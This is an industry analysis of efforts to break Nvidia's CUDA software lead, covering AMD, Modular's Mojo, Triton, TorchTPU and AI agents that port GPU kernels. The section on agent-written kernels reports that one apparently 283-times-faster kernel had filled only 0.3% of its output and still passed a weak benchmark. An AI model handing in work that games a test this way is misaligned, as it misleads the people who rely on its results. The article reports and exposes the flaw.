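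Nvidia also tuned its libraries for TensorFlow and PyTorch, which saved Google and Meta work but tied both frameworks to its GPUs. Peddie argues that 15 years of libraries, tools and habits protect Nvidia more than its compiler does. Some of that lead is still measurable. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes Meta training recommendation models on tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X GPUs. Overall speed was comparable to Nvidia's, but matrix multiplication was slower. AMD's library performs worse on irregularly shaped matrices, and the chip emulates one number format that Nvidia's hardware supports directly.

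New methods and models usually reach Nvidia's chips first. FlashAttention-3, a fast version of the attention operation, worked only on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs when it came out. But this lead has shrunk quickly. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in the SemiAnalysis article *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD spent many months trying to match Nvidia at serving DeepSeek's R1 model across several servers. When MiniMax released M3 in 2026, AMD had a comparable set-up ready on the first day. AMD says that it took the lead on M3 within days and that Nvidia "caught up fast".

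Networking is a bigger problem for challengers. Large models run on many chips, and Nvidia designs the switches that connect its chips. AMD's new Helios rack connects 72 GPUs through Broadcom's switches. Shan and colleagues report that up to 85% of the links need extra chips to regenerate the signal. They also report that AMD had no equivalent of Nvidia's nightly tests for network cards under Kubernetes, the system most operators use to run inference on many servers.

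The GPUs themselves are more closely matched. AMD's MI455X has 432 GB of memory and reads it at 23.3 terabytes a second, compared with 288 GB and 22 terabytes a second for Nvidia's Rubin. But AMD uses much more silicon to reach those figures, and Shan and colleagues expect Nvidia's racks to be in large-scale use first.

Portable software can affect the libraries, programming habits and early model support that favor CUDA. A company that writes a kernel in Mojo can run it on another maker's GPU, its programmers learn a language that isn't tied to Nvidia, and Modular can add support for a new model on several chips at once. Software can also reduce the delay before chips start exchanging data, but it can't fix a weak signal in a rack or improve a GPU's design.

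AMD is also making its chips easier for Nvidia users to program. The MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as Nvidia's GPUs do, and supports Nvidia's NVFP4 number format. But its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's, so AMD has to maintain separate kernels for the two generations. A language like Mojo could therefore save work even for a company that uses only AMD chips.

### Why OpenCL fell short

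OpenCL was an earlier attempt to create one language for every maker's chips. Lattner was one of its lead engineers at Apple, which handed it to the Khronos consortium in 2008. In *What about OpenCL and CUDA C++ alternatives?*, Lattner (2025) blames much of its failure in AI on competition between the consortium's members. Chipmakers kept new features secret until their products shipped, so the shared standard always lagged behind their chips. Apple had also contributed a specification without a complete working implementation, so each chipmaker built its own version. Programs that ran well on one version might not run well on another.

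OpenCL also never gained a standard way to use the matrix units in modern accelerators. Lattner estimates that this often made OpenCL 5 to 10 times slower than CUDA for AI. Nvidia had little reason to help, and its own OpenCL support did not cover those units.

One programmer with more than ten years of OpenCL experience disputes part of this history. The programmer says OpenCL had few vendor-specific extensions when version 1.2 began to threaten CUDA, and blames its failure on deliberate sabotage by chipmakers, incompetence at AMD and poor decisions at Khronos. Lattner and the programmer disagree about the technical cause, but both say competing chipmakers had reasons to let a common standard fail. Lattner was also selling an alternative when he wrote his account.

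He concluded that a successful replacement for CUDA needs a working implementation, strong leadership, fast development and top speed on the market leader's hardware. Modular has the first three. Its speed on Nvidia's GPUs is less certain, because the independent tests of MAX and Mojo gave mixed results.

Lattner was "even more skeptical" of Intel's oneAPI than of OpenCL because he considered it "controlled by a single hardware vendor competing with all the others". The same concern now applies to Modular, which Qualcomm has controlled since July 2026.

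### The alternatives in 2026

Modular's competitors work at different levels of the software, and a company can use several of them together.

| Software | Level | Who controls it | Chips | Evident use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | kernels | open source, led by OpenAI | Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs; several Chinese accelerators | PyTorch's compiler; vLLM |
| ROCm, with its CUDA-like language HIP | everything from the driver to the libraries | AMD | AMD's | Meta, Anthropic |
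| XLA | compiler for whole models | open source, led by Google | Google's TPUs; also CPUs and GPUs | a main route to TPUs |
| SYCL and oneAPI | kernels and libraries in C++ | Khronos for SYCL; the UXL Foundation for oneAPI | Intel's; Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs through add-ons | scientific computing, robotics; little for large language models |
| PyTorch with vLLM | describing and serving models | PyTorch Foundation | most data-centre accelerators, through each maker's own back end | the layer most AI developers see |
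| Mojo and MAX | kernels, compiler and serving | Modular, owned by Qualcomm | Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm; TPU and Trainium in progress | a few named companies |

Triton is Mojo's closest rival. Programmers using Triton describe operations on blocks of numbers, and the compiler divides the work between threads. This takes less effort than controlling threads directly, which Mojo allows, but gives programmers less control when they are trying to get the last bit of speed from the chip. Many people use Triton without knowing it, because PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code for them. *InCoder-32B* (2026) also notes Triton's use in vLLM and in Liger-Kernel, a library of training kernels. NAND Research judges that Triton has more developers than Mojo and is more closely integrated with PyTorch.

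The XLA compiler generates much of the code that engineers would otherwise write, while MAX relies more on hand-written kernels. Lattner (2025) explains in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 6* that compilers like XLA became necessary because PyTorch grew to thousands of operations, too many to hand-tune for every new chip.

AMD's ROCm has improved more than the others. Shan and colleagues write that SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia in AI accelerators and now gives it a "great chance", provided AMD fixes its rack production and its shortage of test machines. SemiAnalysis uses ROCm every day and says it reports more of its bugs than anyone else, so its change of mind deserves some weight.

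PyTorch and vLLM are probably the most serious competition for MAX, because they let developers switch chips without learning anything new. Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, said in July that customers work in serving frameworks and rarely mention CUDA to him, according to the Chinese news report *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (快科技, 2026). AMD has a commercial interest in this claim, but other chipmakers are investing as though it were true.

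On 20 October Google released TorchTPU, which it built with Meta. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, describes it as an open-source "native" PyTorch back end, meaning that ordinary PyTorch code can run on TPUs. 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026) reports that Google tested it on up to 8,000 TPUs and connected it to vLLM and SGLang. In a training test with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the model's calculations used up to 52% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity. Amazon opened a public beta of TorchNeuron, a similar product for Trainium, at the same time. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) notes that some models may still need design changes or custom kernels to get the best performance from TPUs.

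If every chipmaker supplies a good PyTorch back end, most users will get hardware portability without Modular. They won't necessarily get performance portability, since the quality of each back end depends on its maker's testing. For example, AMD's engineers wanted vLLM to run at least 90% as many blocking tests on AMD's GPUs as on Nvidia's. (A blocking test must pass before anyone can add new code.) Shan and colleagues report that this work went backwards in July when AMD's managers moved the test machines elsewhere. Modular could do better by testing every chip the same way, but its list of thoroughly tested GPUs is still short.

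### Nvidia's response

Nvidia made its own GPUs easier to program in December 2025 by adding CUDA Tile, which lets programmers work with blocks of numbers, much as Triton does. Nvidia calls it one of the most fundamental additions since CUDA's invention. To add up 256 numbers, a programmer can ask for the sum of a tile, and the compiler decides which threads to use and how they exchange values. The compiler also handles the matrix units, so the same kernel should work on later Nvidia GPUs with differently designed matrix units.

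Programmers can write tile kernels in Python and compile them for the GPU through a new intermediate form, Tile IR. The only targets NVIDIA lists are three generations of its own GPUs. NVIDIA's *cuTile* collects posts showing that the programming model reached Julia in March 2026 and Rust by September, and that AI agents translate kernels from Python into both languages.

CUDA Tile takes away some of Mojo's appeal, because programmers who like Nvidia's chips but dislike CUDA's complexity can now write simpler code without leaving CUDA. CUDA Tile doesn't help those who want to use AMD's or Qualcomm's chips, and code written for it adds to what a company would have to translate before switching to them.

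Lattner thinks CUDA's age limits how far Nvidia can take it. He compared adapting it to AI with trying to make Microsoft Windows fit a phone, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider article. Nvidia replied that its closely integrated hardware and software become more valuable as companies deploy AI models. A year earlier, Lattner had conceded in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* (2025) that CUDA "works, and nothing else comes close".

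### Can AI agents do the porting instead?

In November 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had got prompt processing for one AI model working on AMD's MI355X in about three days. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that such work had previously taken up to 12 months and that Claude wrote almost all the kernels by itself. This was only one stage of inference for one model, and 12 months is a maximum, so the typical saving may be smaller. Even so, three days is far less than the two years that open-source attention kernels took to reach full speed on Nvidia's H100.

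Jeremy Nixon, the founder of a start-up called Infinity, said that agents had rebuilt a CUDA-like set of software for d-Matrix's chips in 10 hours. Xu Bing, the founder of another AI software company, INT21, cautioned in the same article that people still have to check and optimise what agents write.

If porting really takes days, a company could ask an agent to rewrite its CUDA code for each new chip and never adopt a common layer. The computing cost wouldn't prevent this. *KernelGenBench* spent about $20,000 on 15 billion tokens, or $1.33 per million. On its most expensive platform, Claude Code used 173 million tokens to attempt 110 operations, or about $230 at that average price. The true cost is probably several times higher because the model was one of the more expensive in the study, but that would still be less than a week of an engineer's pay.

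The quality of the kernels is a better reason for doubt. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) gave five AI model set-ups 60 single operations to implement on Nvidia's A100, then excluded four that the benchmark couldn't check properly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 91.1% of the remaining 56 right. The researchers confirmed that 22 of its kernels were faster than the best PyTorch version, typically by a factor of 1.235. The best open-weight set-up got 30.4% right.

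They needed their own checks because the benchmark accepted some kernels that did almost nothing. One appeared to be 283 times faster than PyTorch, but it had filled in only 0.3% of its output. The correct answers were so close to zero that the benchmark accepted the blanks.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much of a real program such kernels could improve. The saving depends on each operation's share of the running time:

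time saved = share of running time × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

For a language model with 70 billion weights, operations for which Nvidia's libraries or FlashAttention were already excellent took 86% of the time, and operations with room for improvement took 8.9%. The researchers estimated that AI-written kernels would save 1.3% overall, using a success rate of 42% and a speed-up of 1.55 times from a separate test on recommendation systems. With the figures from the general benchmark, the saving would be about 0.7%.

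The saving would be much larger on a chip with poor libraries. Suppose matrix multiplication and attention take 86% of the time but run at half the speed they could. An agent that doubled their speed would cut the total time by 43%. Agents could therefore help Nvidia's challengers much more than they could help Nvidia, at least if they can write good kernels for the challengers' chips.

That is where agents have been least reliable. *KernelGenBench* tested AutoKernel, a kernel-writing agent, with the Chinese model GLM-5.0, and it got 87% of the operations right on Nvidia's A100 but only 25% on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Some of the failures came from the chip's software, which lacked certain features or crashed during compilation. The choice of agent can matter as much as the chip. AKO4all, another specialised agent, running Opus 4.6, got at least 80% right on all six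 platforms. On five of them, its correct kernels were on average as fast as the existing ones or up to 12% faster, but on the sixth they ran at less than a third of the speed.

Agents also have less training data on obscure hardware. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) writes kernels for several kinds of accelerator, including Meta's own MTIA chip. Public training data contains very little about MTIA, so Meta's engineers had to give the agent documentation on the chip's programming model and tuning options. Qualcomm would probably face the same problem with its HBC accelerator, which nobody outside the company can use yet.

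These results support the case for giving agents one well-tested target. An agent writes a kernel, compiles it, tests it and tries again, so it benefits from clear errors, good examples and reliable tests. The choice of language alone can make a difference. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, a small Qwen model got 10.7% of the kernels right in Triton and none in CUDA, mostly because its CUDA programs failed to compile.

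A shared layer also reduces maintenance. A company with ten models on four kinds of chip could have 40 separate ports, and a new driver or model version might break any of them. With a shared layer it would have ten model descriptions and four back ends, or 14 parts, though it would still have to check the speed of all 40 combinations.

PyTorch and Triton offer much the same benefit as Modular's software, and agents have seen far more examples of both than of Mojo. Mojo's open compiler and public tests should help agents learn it, but AMD has the same advantage because its compiler and kernels are mostly open source. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes the company's own agent, which optimises kernels in HIP, Triton and FlyDSL.

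Test hardware may turn out to be the scarce resource. Every agent needs GPUs to run its code, and one engineer may supervise dozens of agents. Shan and colleagues report that AMD expected to add about 8,000 GPUs for internal development in 2026 but would still have less than a tenth as many as Nvidia. Modular needs test machines from every maker whose chips it supports, and Qualcomm can afford them more easily than a start-up could.

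Faster porting reduces the value of the kernels Modular has already written, but it also helps Modular support new chips. The Cloud AI 100 port took up to six months. If agents could cut that to a few weeks, Modular could support more chips with the same staff. But a chipmaker could also use agents to write its own PyTorch back end in a few weeks, and then it would not need Modular.

### What Modular adds for the largest buyers

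The biggest AI companies have already moved much of their work off Nvidia's chips. Anthropic, the clearest case, announced plans in October 2025 to use up to one million of Google's TPUs (*Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*). Its Claude models also run on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, according to daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*. AMD says Anthropic will install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450-series GPUs.

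OpenAI had been running models on AMD's Helios racks for three months by July 2026, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. Meta uses hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference, alongside Nvidia's GPUs and its own MTIA chips. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta now also has TPUs.

Modular can offer these companies little that they don't already have. On Trainium, Anthropic uses its own inference engine and writes all its own kernels, according to SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*. At that scale, even a small gain in speed pays for a team of specialists. If a company spends $5 billion a year on one kind of chip, kernels that are 2% faster save about $100 million a year.

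Meta's experience is also an argument against writing a model once and running it everywhere. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* reports that moving a model directly from Nvidia's GPUs to AMD's wasn't enough to get good results, so Meta's engineers changed the model's structure to suit the chip. A portable kernel language might have saved them some work on the kernels, but they would still have had to work out how to redesign the model.

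Smaller customers still seem to find CUDA hard to leave. Business Insider reported that internal Amazon documents described it as a main obstacle to the adoption of Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia AI chips. So Trainium can run Claude on an enormous scale and still be unattractive to a company without Anthropic's engineers. Such companies are Modular's best opportunity, although Amazon is also targeting them with TorchNeuron.

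Modular probably has most to offer to companies that write unusual kernels but have few specialists, such as trading firms, and to chipmakers too small to build all their own software. ServeTheHome, whose staff had been working with an accelerator from the small Chinese chipmaker Houmo, thought Houmo needed "something like this". These customers could give Modular a good business, but together they buy far fewer chips than Meta or Anthropic, so winning them would take little revenue from Nvidia.

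### How many people use Mojo and MAX?

Neither Modular nor Qualcomm has published the number of people or companies that use Mojo or MAX. The available measures are indirect.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of downloads a month in September 2025 | developers were trying the software | how many people they were, and whether they kept using it |
| Billions of tokens a minute for MiniMax in August 2026 | MAX can handle heavy production traffic | how many other companies rely on it |
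| Named customers such as Inworld and Hippocratic AI | some businesses chose it over other engines | how much of their work runs on it |
| More than 10,000 organisations using BentoML | Modular bought a widely used product | whether any of them use Mojo or MAX |

Download counts can overstate how many people use the software, because automated tests often download a new copy each time they run. If 20 companies each ran such tests 50 times a day, they would produce 30,000 downloads a month, even if they had only a few hundred programmers between them.

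MiniMax's traffic is stronger evidence, but Modular's own engineers tune and run that deployment. It shows that Modular can operate MAX at scale, but a company installing MAX on its own machines would depend more on documentation and outside expertise. Modular Cloud had also been available for months through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. Customers who use it that way may not know that MAX produced their answers, so they add to Modular's traffic without increasing the number of people who can program with its software.

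Mojo looks less established than MAX. Agarwal and colleagues tested kernels in Triton and CUDA, *KernelGenBench* used Triton, and AMD's agent covers HIP, Triton and FlyDSL. None included Mojo. Researchers tend to test languages that are already widely used, and companies then improve their AI models on the languages researchers test, so being left out could slow Mojo's adoption further.

Most of this evidence comes from the months before or just after Modular opened the compiler in August, which is too early for the release to have had much effect. Mojo is also unfinished. Its website lists the features for systems and accelerator programming as complete, but better packaging and tools for larger applications are still in progress. Peddie expects the next 18 months of work on libraries to matter more than the release, so a fair test would come in early 2028.
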